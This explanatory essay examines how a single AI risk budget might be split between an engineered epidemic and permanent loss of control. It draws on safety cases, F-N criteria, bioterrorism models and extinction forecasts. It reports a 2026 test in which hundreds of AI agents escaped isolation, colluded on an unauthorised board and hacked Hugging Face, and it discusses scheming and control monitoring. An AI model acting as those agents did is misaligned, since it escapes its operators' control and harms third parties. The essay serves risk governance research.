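# Comparing AI threats of unequal severity within one acceptable-risk budget

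## What a shared risk budget is and why severity complicates it

An acceptable-risk budget is the total risk that a decision-maker will tolerate from an activity over a stated period, divided among the different ways the activity could do harm. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors have set numerical limits on risk for decades. Researchers who work on the most capable AI systems have proposed that a developer or regulator similarly set one limit on the chance that a system causes a catastrophe, then give each threat a share of it. The worst threats on their lists are very different. People might use an AI system to make a weapon, such as an engineered pathogen, and kill millions. Or AI systems might permanently escape human control, and humanity might die out or lose any say in its own future. It is not obvious what a single limit covering both threats would commit a developer or regulator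 to.

### Safety cases, threat pathways and budgets

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports that six British industries already use them and applies the method to AI. The main claim in an AI safety case is that the chance of a catastrophe while the system is in use stays below a threshold, such as 0.1%. The developer has to make the argument, and an outside evaluator judges it.

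Clymer and colleagues ask the developer to break the claim "This system won't cause a catastrophe" into particular outcomes to rule out, such as the system developing weapons of mass destruction, because the claim is too vague to argue for directly. Each outcome is the end of a threat pathway, a chain of events by which an AI system could lead to that harm. The steps in a biological attack might be forming the idea, acquiring the pathogen, growing it in quantity, preparing it for use, and releasing it. The chance of the whole pathway is the product of the chances of its steps, each calculated assuming the earlier ones succeeded. If each of the five steps has a one in ten chance, the whole pathway has a one in 100,000 chance.

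A shared risk budget applies when there are several pathways to catastrophe. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes a numerical risk tolerance as something developers may "spend" by allotting portions of it to different capabilities. A company keen to improve its model's coding, for example, might reserve a larger portion for AI-enabled cyberattacks. In a hypothetical case, a regulator allows a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and the developer assigns 0.7% to a cyberattack on a power grid and 0.3% to an engineered epidemic. If each threat stays within its share, the chance that at least one happens cannot exceed 1%. With figures this small, the sum is also close to the true chance, which is 0.998% if the threats are independent and each uses its full share.

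*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for tracking AI risk continuously, adds shares in the same way, but assigns them to a system's datasets, hardware and models rather than to threats.

The size of the budget, and often the probabilities too, must come from outside the safety case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) takes the acceptable level of risk as given, assuming someone has already weighed it against the system's benefits. Campos and colleagues think a regulator should do this through a democratic process. Clymer and colleagues make probabilities optional in a safety case. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues go further in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). They argue that safety cases do not set out to estimate how likely or severe a harm is, so a separate risk model has to supply those estimates. They seem right at least about budgets. An argument without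 probabilities may persuade an evaluator that a system is safe, but it can't show how much of a 1% budget the system uses.

### Likelihood, severity and two kinds of threshold

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, so a one in a thousand chance doesn't describe a risk until the harm is specified. Severity can be measured in deaths, in money, or by qualities such as whether the harm is reversible.

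A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. The US aviation regulator, for example, limits the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards, such as a score on a test of hacking skill. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example that uses both. If a model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, its developer must maintain a set level of information security, because experts have judged that this keeps the yearly risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1%. The 60% score is the capability threshold, and the 1% yearly chance of that damage is the risk threshold.

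In practice, developers still rely on capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down one developer because its stated tolerances carried no probabilities. Developers have a respectable reason for relying on capability thresholds, since risk estimates for AI are much less reliable than tests of ability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) concedes this and advises companies to use risk thresholds mainly as a guide to where the capability thresholds should go. But risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well prepared society is. Capability scores are also hard to use in a shared budget because a hacking score and a biology score have no common unit, so nobody can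 add them up.

### When probabilities add up

A shared limit looks workable because probabilities have a common unit. In the invented case above, 1% is a correct ceiling on the chance that at least one threat on the list happens, whatever the list contains. But the ceiling doesn't account for how severe each threat is.

Suppose the grid attack would kill 1,000 people and the epidemic a million. With shares of 0.7% and 0.3%, the average toll is 7 + 3,000 = 3,007 deaths a year. If the developer swaps the two shares, the total is still 1%, so a rule that limits only the total would allow the change. Yet the average toll rises to 3 + 7,000 = 7,003 deaths a year, more than twice as high. Adding probabilities across threats is harmless only if the outcomes are similar enough that the decision-maker does not mind how the budget is divided among them.

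Koessler and colleagues count a common unit of harm, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, among the advantages of risk thresholds, because it lets a regulator set limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons at the same level and spread safety effort consistently. Regulators with long experience, such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees workplace safety, are warier. The HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) warns that adding up different kinds of risk, or even comparing them, may require weights on which nobody has agreed. Its examples include the death of a child compared with that of an elderly person, and the fear of irreversibly harming future generations. For AI, Ziosi and colleagues point out that the harms range from economic loss to violated rights and may seem impossible to put on one scale. They also leave open whether one unacceptable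 risk should make the total unacceptable.

These worries are less serious when both threats kill people, since deaths can at least be counted. They remain because survivors of an epidemic can rebuild, whereas recovery from a permanent loss of control is impossible by definition.

### Four families of criterion

Rules for deciding whether a total risk is acceptable handle severity in roughly four ways, which differ a good deal in the information they require.

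A probability-only budget limits the chance of any outcome that counts as a catastrophe, however bad it is. It requires a severity floor, meaning the smallest harm that counts, and an estimate of the chance of crossing it. Clymer and colleagues mention billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as possible floors. No one has to estimate how severe the harm above the floor would be, which helps when evidence about the worst cases is limited.

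Expected harm, the calculation that exposed the swap above, is the sum over all outcomes of probability times severity. When the unit is deaths per year, risk analysts call the result potential loss of life, as in *Risk metrics*, a set of definitions from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). This criterion needs more information than the other three because every outcome must have a severity number in the same unit. Ziosi and colleagues caution that such numbers can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are, especially in comparisons between unlike fields. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* questions the multiplication itself. It argues that rational people are normally averse to large losses, so society should count the loss of N lives as at least N times as bad as the loss of one. If so, expected deaths give a huge disaster the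 least weight it could deserve, and a cautious regulator would give it more.

An F-N criterion (F for frequency, N for number of deaths) limits how often accidents of each size may happen. It requires a frequency and a death toll for every accident the analyst can foresee, which is about as much information as calculating expected harm requires. But because each size has its own limit, a regulator can be stricter about large accidents without choosing one exchange rate for all sizes.

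Severity tiers are classes of outcome, each with its own probability limit. Apart from a probability-only rule, they require the least detail about severity, because the analyst only has to place each outcome in the right class. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) summarises the classes that the International Electrotechnical Commission uses for electronic safety systems. Minor injuries are "negligible", major injuries "marginal", one death is "critical" and several deaths are "catastrophic". Three deaths and three million fall in the same class, so within its top tier this scheme ignores differences in severity, as a probability-only budget does. Separating an epidemic from the end of humanity would require more tiers above "catastrophic".

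### Reading an F-N graph

An F-N curve plots, for each number N, the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people. The words "or more" confuse most first-time readers, but a hypothetical plant with only three possible accidents can make them clear.

| Accident | Deaths | Yearly frequency of this accident | F: yearly frequency of at least this many deaths | Limit under 0.1 ÷ N | Limit under 0.1 ÷ N² |
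|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 2 | 0.01 | 0.0111 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Explosion | 40 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.0025 | 0.0000625 |
| Gas release | 500 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0000004 |

The fire happens once in a hundred years, but the curve at N = 2 is at 0.0111 because the explosion and the gas release also kill at least two people. From there the curve runs level until N = 40, drops, runs level again until N = 500, and then falls to zero, so it descends in steps from left to right. Both axes are usually logarithmic, with each gridline ten times the one before, because the rare large accidents would otherwise be hard to see.

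The regulator then draws a criterion line, and the curve must stay below it everywhere. Under the gentler line in the table, the permitted frequency falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, and the plant passes at all three points. The steeper line permits the same frequency for a single death, but the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. Under the steeper line the fire still passes, but the explosion is about 18 times too frequent and the gas release 250 times. The plant's expected harm is 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.11 deaths a year under either line, which is also the area under the staircase drawn on ordinary axes.

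A real graph, published by Hong Kong's Environmental Protection Department for a site labelled OWTF 2, has the same form. The horizontal axis shows deaths, from 1 to 10,000, and the vertical axis shows frequency, from one in a billion to one in a hundred per year. The potential loss of life is 0.00000642 deaths a year without some proposed developments and 0.00000848 with them, or roughly one death in 156,000 years and one in 118,000. Lines divide the graph into an unacceptable region at the top, an acceptable one at the bottom and a band between them labelled ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". This rule obliges whoever runs a hazard to keep reducing the risk until the money, time or trouble needed for the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. The rule does not require spending £1 million to spare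 five staff bruised knees, but it does require spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

### One person's risk and many deaths at once

Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of dying from a given hazard. Societal risk is the risk of many deaths in a single event, which an F-N curve shows. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces both measures to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who wrote about the public acceptance of risk in the 1960s. Regulators use both because they address different concerns. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, the individual measure is about equity, or how harm falls across a population, and the societal measure is about total effect.

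Two plants can pose the same individual risk but very different societal risks. Suppose a village of 1,000 people sits beside a plant whose only possible accident kills one resident, at random, once in a thousand years. Each villager's risk is one in a million per year. If the plant is replaced by one that kills the whole village once in a million years, each villager's risk stays the same, and so do expected deaths, at 0.001 a year. Only the F-N curve shows that the second plant can wipe out the village.

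HSE treats an individual risk below one in a million per year as broadly acceptable, and it sets the upper limit at one in 1,000 per year for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public. HSE says these upper limits rarely determine what is allowed, because a hazard that reaches them tends to raise wider societal concerns first, and those often decide the matter. If an event would kill all of humanity, each person's risk from it equals its probability, so the public limit, read on its own, would permit a one in 10,000 chance every year of killing everybody. HSE plainly did not intend this, since the same document says that society regards some risks as unacceptable because their consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood.

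## How far apart the two threats are: an engineered epidemic and permanent loss of control

A published risk model for an engineered epidemic includes a number for each step from the would-be attacker to the death toll. Permanent loss of control has competing definitions and many forecasts, but no comparable model. A single budget for both threats therefore has to rely on figures of very uneven quality.

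### A model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how likely it is that one person, or a very small group, makes a virus and starts an epidemic with it. He worked at GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy, and wanted to turn the biology tests that AI companies run on their models into estimates of risk to the public. His model multiplies six quantities:

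- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share who could carry out the rest of a plan without anyone stopping them
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a released virus "takes off", which Righetti defines as killing at least 10,000 people
- the number of people who die if it does

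The first five steps give the yearly chance of an epidemic, and the sixth converts that chance into deaths. Righetti estimated the early steps separately for biologists with a PhD, people with a science or engineering degree, and everyone else. He had good data on how many such people there are, and a large literature on how many people natural pandemics kill. He had very little data on how many people would try to start an epidemic, so he estimated that number partly by comparison with other rare crimes, such as attempts to assassinate American presidents.

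| Scenario | Yearly chance of an epidemic (90% range) | Deaths if one takes off (90% range) | Deaths per year (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
| AI helps with laboratory work and planning | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| AI also helps to discover new viruses | 1.3% (0.17% to 14.63%) | 10 million (0.1 to 100 million) | 52,000 (4,000 to 985,000) |

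The second row describes future AI systems without safeguards that pass two tests. They must raise the share of science graduates who can make a virus by ten percentage points in a randomised trial, and a panel of security experts must rate plans made with their help as satisfactory. The number of capable people then grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, because most newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers much less likely to try than trained biologists.

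The ranges are very wide. The top of the baseline range, 1.4%, is above the central estimate for the second scenario, so Righetti's uncertainty about today's risk is larger than the effect he expects from AI.

Righetti paid six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record at prediction, to review the model. Their median estimates were close to his, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% in the second scenario and deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the reviewers had read his draft and reasoning before giving their own numbers, a trade-off he acknowledges. Some also disagreed so strongly about individual steps that their ranges did not overlap.

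### Why the published figures do not multiply

Multiplying across a row of the table doesn't give the listed result because the columns contain different kinds of average, not because of an error. In the baseline row, 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750, but the table lists 2,000. In the second row, 1.05% of 2.5 million is 26,250, but the table lists 14,000.

Righetti ran his model 100,000 times, each time drawing a random value for every quantity from its range and multiplying the values together (a Monte Carlo simulation). The yearly deaths in the table are the median, or middle, results of those runs. The 2.5 million is closer to a mean, taken over a range that runs from an outbreak on the scale of Ebola to one slightly smaller than COVID-19. A few huge values can pull a mean far above the median. A typical toll of about 1.3 million would produce both published totals, and that is a plausible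 median for a range with a mean of 2.5 million.

This matters for a budget because expected harm is a mean. Suppose the simulated results follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve when drawn on a logarithmic axis and is the shape Righetti assumes for many of his inputs. His 90% ranges then imply a mean about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and nearly 60,000 with AI help. A regulator who used the headline medians as expected harm would understate it about fourfold.

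### Trials with novices

Righetti's second scenario depends on a trial result that nobody had when he built the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the first large trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of summer 2025, with safety filters switched off. Participants had eight weeks to complete tasks that together stand in for making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

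That is far from a ten-point rise, but with nine successes in all, the trial could not detect a modest effect. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

Righetti, who helped run the trial, interpreted it in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. The result surprised most of the experts, and several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. He also cautioned that the trial covered only novices, that it reflected conditions in mid-2025, and that participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well.

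Later work supports the caution. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on biology problems that need only a computer, and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (November 2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the laboratory trial's transcripts and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. So bad advice, and not only a lack of practical skill, held novices back in 2025, and the advice has since improved.

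In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to estimate the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate changed only a little, from 0.3% before they saw the trial's results to 0.2% afterwards. It would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. These estimates use a different minimum severity from Righetti's and include laboratory leaks, so they do not confirm his model, but they are of the same order of magnitude as his.

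### Degrees of lost control

No one has built a chain of estimates like Righetti's for loss of control, and researchers do not even agree on what the phrase means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the existing definitions and found that some require the loss to be irreversible while others do not. They proposed to sort cases along two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They then distinguished three degrees:

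- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though still possible, to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues placed 12 scenarios from the literature on the graph by using economic damage as a proxy for both axes, each on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100. They say the boundaries are not exact. A larger problem is that one proxy can't measure the two axes separately. A disaster that costs a trillion dollars and ends after a month could score higher than an irreversible failure that does little economic damage, and for a budget the second may be the one that matters. Stix and colleagues also decline to estimate how likely any scenario is, so their work helps to classify a loss of control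 but not to assign it a share of a budget.

An incident in July 2026 fell far short of the top of this scale. AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR reported in August 2026, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scoring them.

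Hundreds of AI agents cooperated against the wishes of the people running them, which is a serious failure. On Apollo's axes it still seems to be a deviation, because the harm was a computer break-in and people could stop the agents and study what they had done. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the break-in led OpenAI to pause parts of its work on its most advanced models. In the same article, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagined more persistent agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control.

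### Forecasts of extinction and disempowerment

There is no model for calculating the probability of the worst case, so estimates of it rely on opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the best-known survey result, from AI researchers in 2023. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects more recent estimates from individual researchers. Where the forecaster gave a period, the last column below converts the estimate to a constant yearly rate.

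| Who | Outcome | Estimate | Period | Constant yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament forecasters | Extinction from AI | About 3% | This century | About 0.04% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | None given | n/a |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Over 10% | Ten years | Over 1% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction | About 50% | None given | n/a |
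| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% | Three years | About 33% |

The yearly rates differ by a factor of about 800. Some of that gap comes from the questions, since Williams's figure is conditional. A constant rate is also a crude assumption for a technology that changes every few months. Even so, a limit of 0.1% a year would be more than twice the tournament's rate and less than a tenth of Hubinger's. The forecasts also cover all AI worldwide, whereas a developer's budget covers only its own systems.

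The mean answer in the 2023 survey was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. When an audience at a Harvard event answered a similar question, the mean was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the framing of the 2023 question was itself at fault.

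*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the result of asking 241 AI models the 2023 question. It is hard to know how much weight to give the 10% estimate, because models learn from what people have written and so are not an independent source.

Other recent statements concern loss of control. Respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* were confident that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Neither statement includes a death toll, and it isn't obvious what toll to assign.

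### Severity as a range, and harms that are not deaths

The two threats overlap in the range of harm they could do. Righetti compared several ways of estimating the average death toll of an epidemic, and most gave between 1 million and 4.5 million. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Well over half of the average comes from a few extremely large epidemics that may never happen. The worst of them might threaten human survival, if anyone could make such a virus. The Hugging Face break-in was a loss of control of a sort, but it did far less harm than an ordinary epidemic.

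Each threat can also worsen the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a catastrophic disruption can speed up human disempowerment, and that dependence on AI can weaken society's protection against catastrophe. For example, an epidemic could leave governments short of staff and keen to hand decisions to machines. A budget that treats the two pathways as separate would not account for these effects.

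*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also distinguishes three things that humanity could permanently lose: its existence, the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and meaningful agency, or a real say in its own future. Permanent loss of any one counts as the worst outcome. Humanity could lose its agency gradually, without an acute disaster.

Suppose AI systems come to run the world's economy and governments, nobody dies early as a result, and people can never regain control. The severity measured in deaths is zero. An expected-harm rule would rank this outcome below a single fatal car crash, and an F-N curve, which starts at one death, would not show it. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their taxonomy because it is so uncertain. The 2023 survey combined disempowerment and extinction in one question, so the answers don't show how much of the 5% involves people dying.

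### One top class for both threats

Severity classes can include harms that have no death toll, but they may not solve this problem. In the largest attempt so far to use them, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants rate anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

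The top level, "catastrophic", begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion in financial loss. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching it if developers and governments carry on as they are. They put weapons and cyberattacks at 21% and AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5%. With cost-effective safeguards, both estimates fell to 12%, and the estimate for AI misalignment, the risk closest to loss of control, fell by 8 points to 9%.

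These numbers can't be compared directly with Righetti's, because a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody counts in full, and the experts could choose whichever kind of harm they found easiest to picture. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Forecasting tournaments that used thresholds for catastrophe as high as 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

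The complete scale, which the research group MIT FutureTech published online, puts "existential threat to humanity" in the same cell as "more than 1 million deaths". The same level includes global democratic collapse and authoritarian lock-in, meaning a dictatorship that nobody can remove. An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people and the end of the human species therefore both score 5. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the anchors at each level might not be equivalent, and that lock-in, for example, might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The scale lets them compare very different harms, but because its top level starts at 1 million deaths, a budget-setter can't use it to decide which of the two threats should get the smaller share.

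### The two-threat example

A worked example helps compare rules that treat severity differently. A developer has a total budget of 0.1% a year for the risk of catastrophe, and its systems pose only two threats. One is an engineered epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, which is Righetti's figure for an epidemic that takes off. The other is a permanent loss of control that kills 8.2 billion, roughly everyone alive, making it 3,280 times as deadly. If the epidemic takes up the whole budget, the average toll is 2,500 deaths a year, compared with 8.2 million if loss of control does.

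This is a simplification. It replaces two overlapping ranges with two points, ignores the ways in which one threat could worsen the other, and counts only deaths. It also leaves open whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, since it would prevent any future generations. How much each simplification matters is easy to check:

- Over Righetti's 90% range for the epidemic, from 100,000 to 10 million deaths, the ratio runs from 82,000 down to 820.
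- If one engineered epidemic in 3,280 killed everybody, the average toll of an epidemic would double to about 5 million, and the ratio would halve.
- If people managed to contain nine losses of control out of ten with hardly any deaths, the average toll would be 820 million, and the ratio 328.
- If the loss of control disempowered people without killing them, and a regulator judged this as bad as 100 million deaths, the ratio would be 40.

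Each of these changes alone leaves loss of control at least 40 times as bad as the epidemic. The epidemic is worse only if loss of control kills almost nobody and the regulator counts only deaths.

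## One probability limit for any catastrophe: the 2024 safety case framework

The 0.1% budget in the two-threat example comes from the safety case framework that Clymer and colleagues published in 2024, where the figure is only an example of an acceptable threshold. The framework is still a clear model of a probability-only budget for AI, although it also includes advice that would turn the budget into a different kind of rule.

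### How the framework arrives at one number

The developer estimates the chance that its AI systems cause a catastrophe during a "deployment window", the period for which an evaluator has approved them. AI systems count as the cause if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without their direct involvement. This covers people misusing AI as well as AI acting on its own, so one limit applies to both threats. The yearly risk depends on the window's length. If an evaluator allows a 0.1% chance for each three-month window and renews approval all year, the allowed yearly chance is about 0.4%. The two-threat example assumes a one-year window.

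After listing the unacceptable outcomes, the developer argues that each is unlikely, using any of four kinds of argument. The developer can argue that the systems are too weak to cause the outcome (inability), that monitoring and restrictions would stop them (control), or that they would behave well even if they could cause it (trustworthiness). The developer can also rely on the judgement of an AI adviser that evaluators have reason to trust (deference).

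The developer can then assign a probability to each claim and combine them. If a catastrophe requires several events, such as the steps of a threat pathway, the developer multiplies their probabilities. If either A or B would be enough for a catastrophe, the combined probability is P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)], where P(A | not B) is the chance of A if B does not happen. With probabilities this small, the result is almost the same as adding them.

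Estimating a single share is much harder. A crude model gives each of *n* AI systems an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a million copies of an AI system running, a one-in-a-billion chance for each uses up the whole 0.1%. Clymer and colleagues reject this model, partly because a developer who catches one copy trying will restrict the others. They instead multiply the chance that AI systems make at least one competent attempt by the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If attempts are independent, the second factor is P(success) ÷ [P(success) + P(caught)].

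Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 50% chance of being detected, and otherwise fails unnoticed. The chance of a success before a detection is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. If there is a 5% chance that the systems make an attempt during the window, the overall chance of success is 0.098%, nearly the whole budget. Clymer and colleagues warn that real attempts are not independent, since an AI system that fails unnoticed may learn from the failure. The calculation also doesn't include severity, so the result is 0.098% whether a success causes a few billion dollars of damage or ends human control.

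### Lower limits for worse outcomes

Clymer and colleagues do think severity matters. They advise regulators to tolerate only "very low levels of risk for the most catastrophic" outcomes. They draw on a risk matrix from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel. It sets five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, against five levels of likelihood, from extremely improbable to frequent. The more severe the outcome, the less likely it has to be. For AI, they suggest a scale that might run from "10 - 100 lives lost" to "total human disempowerment", with a much lower probability limit for disempowerment.

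The advice seems right, but a regulator would still have to work out how much lower the limit should be and how to compute a total once each class has its own limit. The bottom of the scale is also below the framework's example of a severity floor, thousands of deaths, so it isn't clear whether 0.1% would apply to the mildest class or to all the classes together.

A matrix also rates one risk at a time. A developer could describe ten ways of losing control, each acceptable by itself at a chance of one in a million, that together add up to one in 100,000. *Safety case template for frontier AI* assumes in a footnote that acceptable risks add up to an acceptable total. A shared budget is supposed to make that assumption unnecessary.

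### What 0.1% permits in the two-threat example

Without separate limits for worse outcomes, the rule checks only whether the two probabilities add up to 0.1% or less. All the splits in this table pass:

| Split of the 0.1% | Expected deaths a year, epidemic | Expected deaths a year, loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the epidemic | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Nine tenths to the epidemic | 2,250 | 820,000 | 822,250 |
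| Equal | 1,250 | 4.1 million | About 4.1 million |
| All to loss of control | 0 | 8.2 million | 8.2 million |

The permitted expected harm varies by a factor of 3,280, the ratio between the two death tolls. Any budget that limits only probability lets expected harm vary as much as severity varies across the list.

The developer decides how to split the risk budget between threats and has an incentive to split it badly. A small share is most likely to block deployment where safety is hardest to demonstrate, so the developer will want to give that threat a larger share. Safety is probably harder to demonstrate for loss of control than for the other threat, since forecasts of extinction from AI imply yearly rates from about 0.04% to 33%.

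### Simple to state and to check

The rule is still defensible because it is simple. It takes one sentence to state, and an evaluator only has to add up one probability for each outcome. The evaluator also does not have to classify mixed cases. If an AI system escapes human control and then releases a pathogen, the event falls under both threats, but the total is right as long as the developer counts it once. A rule with a different limit for each threat would need a way to decide which limit applies.

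Checking risk estimates has proved harder than adding them up. Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause "severe harm" by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the safety case never defined severe harm, and that DeepMind had written elsewhere that this was for society to decide. The reviewers had to set their own minimum: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

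An evaluator must also judge how far to trust a safety case's argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats confidence in the main claim as a probability separate from the probability of catastrophe. Suppose an evaluator is 95% confident that the chance of catastrophe is within the 0.1% limit, but thinks it would be 10% if the argument is wrong. Taking both possibilities into account, the chance could be as high as 0.6%, six times the limit.

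Ten years without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence that a system meets the 0.1% yearly limit. A system with a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with 99% for a system that meets the limit. These difficulties affect any criterion that uses probabilities, and an expected-harm rule also requires severity estimates. The single probability limit is therefore easier to audit than its rivals, though still not easy.

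### Doing without severity estimates

A second attraction is that nobody has to agree on how bad each outcome would be. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique of AI safety cases from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe that in an ordinary risk assessment, the severity of an existential catastrophe or total disempowerment "would appear to be infinite". If so, expected harm is infinite for any probability above zero, and a regulator could not use it to tell a one in a million risk from a one in ten risk. A probability limit would still distinguish them.

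Feakins and colleagues suggest that the ALARP rule eases the problem, because it lets an organisation accept a risk once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That does not seem to help, since no finite cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite loss. Their observation supports a probability limit for loss of control, but it gives no reason to apply the same limit to an epidemic.

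Nor does the rule avoid severity altogether, because someone has to choose the floor. Feakins and colleagues ask who should decide, and whether a system with the wrong goals becomes a hazard only once it causes billions of dollars in damage. Two accidents that the DeepMind reviewers cite, neither of them caused by AI, show how much depends on the answer:

- In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone.
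- In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after a bad software deployment.

The reviewers cite the CrowdStrike outage and the Knight Capital loss as evidence that ordinary staff under normal oversight can cause severe harm, although the Knight Capital loss is less than half of their $1 billion floor. If an AI system had written the CrowdStrike update, the outage would count as a catastrophe under a floor of billions of dollars. A 0.05% chance of another such outage would then use as much of the risk budget as a 0.05% chance of permanently losing control, while the risk of a loss the size of Knight Capital's would use none.

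The disagreement about severity is also smaller than it seems. In the two-threat example, loss of control remained at least 40 times as bad as the epidemic, and sometimes thousands of times as bad, when the assumptions were varied one at a time. A regulator who accepts any figure in that range has reason to give loss of control a much smaller share of the risk budget. Ignoring severity because the exact ratio is disputed means treating the two threats as equally bad, which almost nobody believes they are.

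### When every outcome is intolerable

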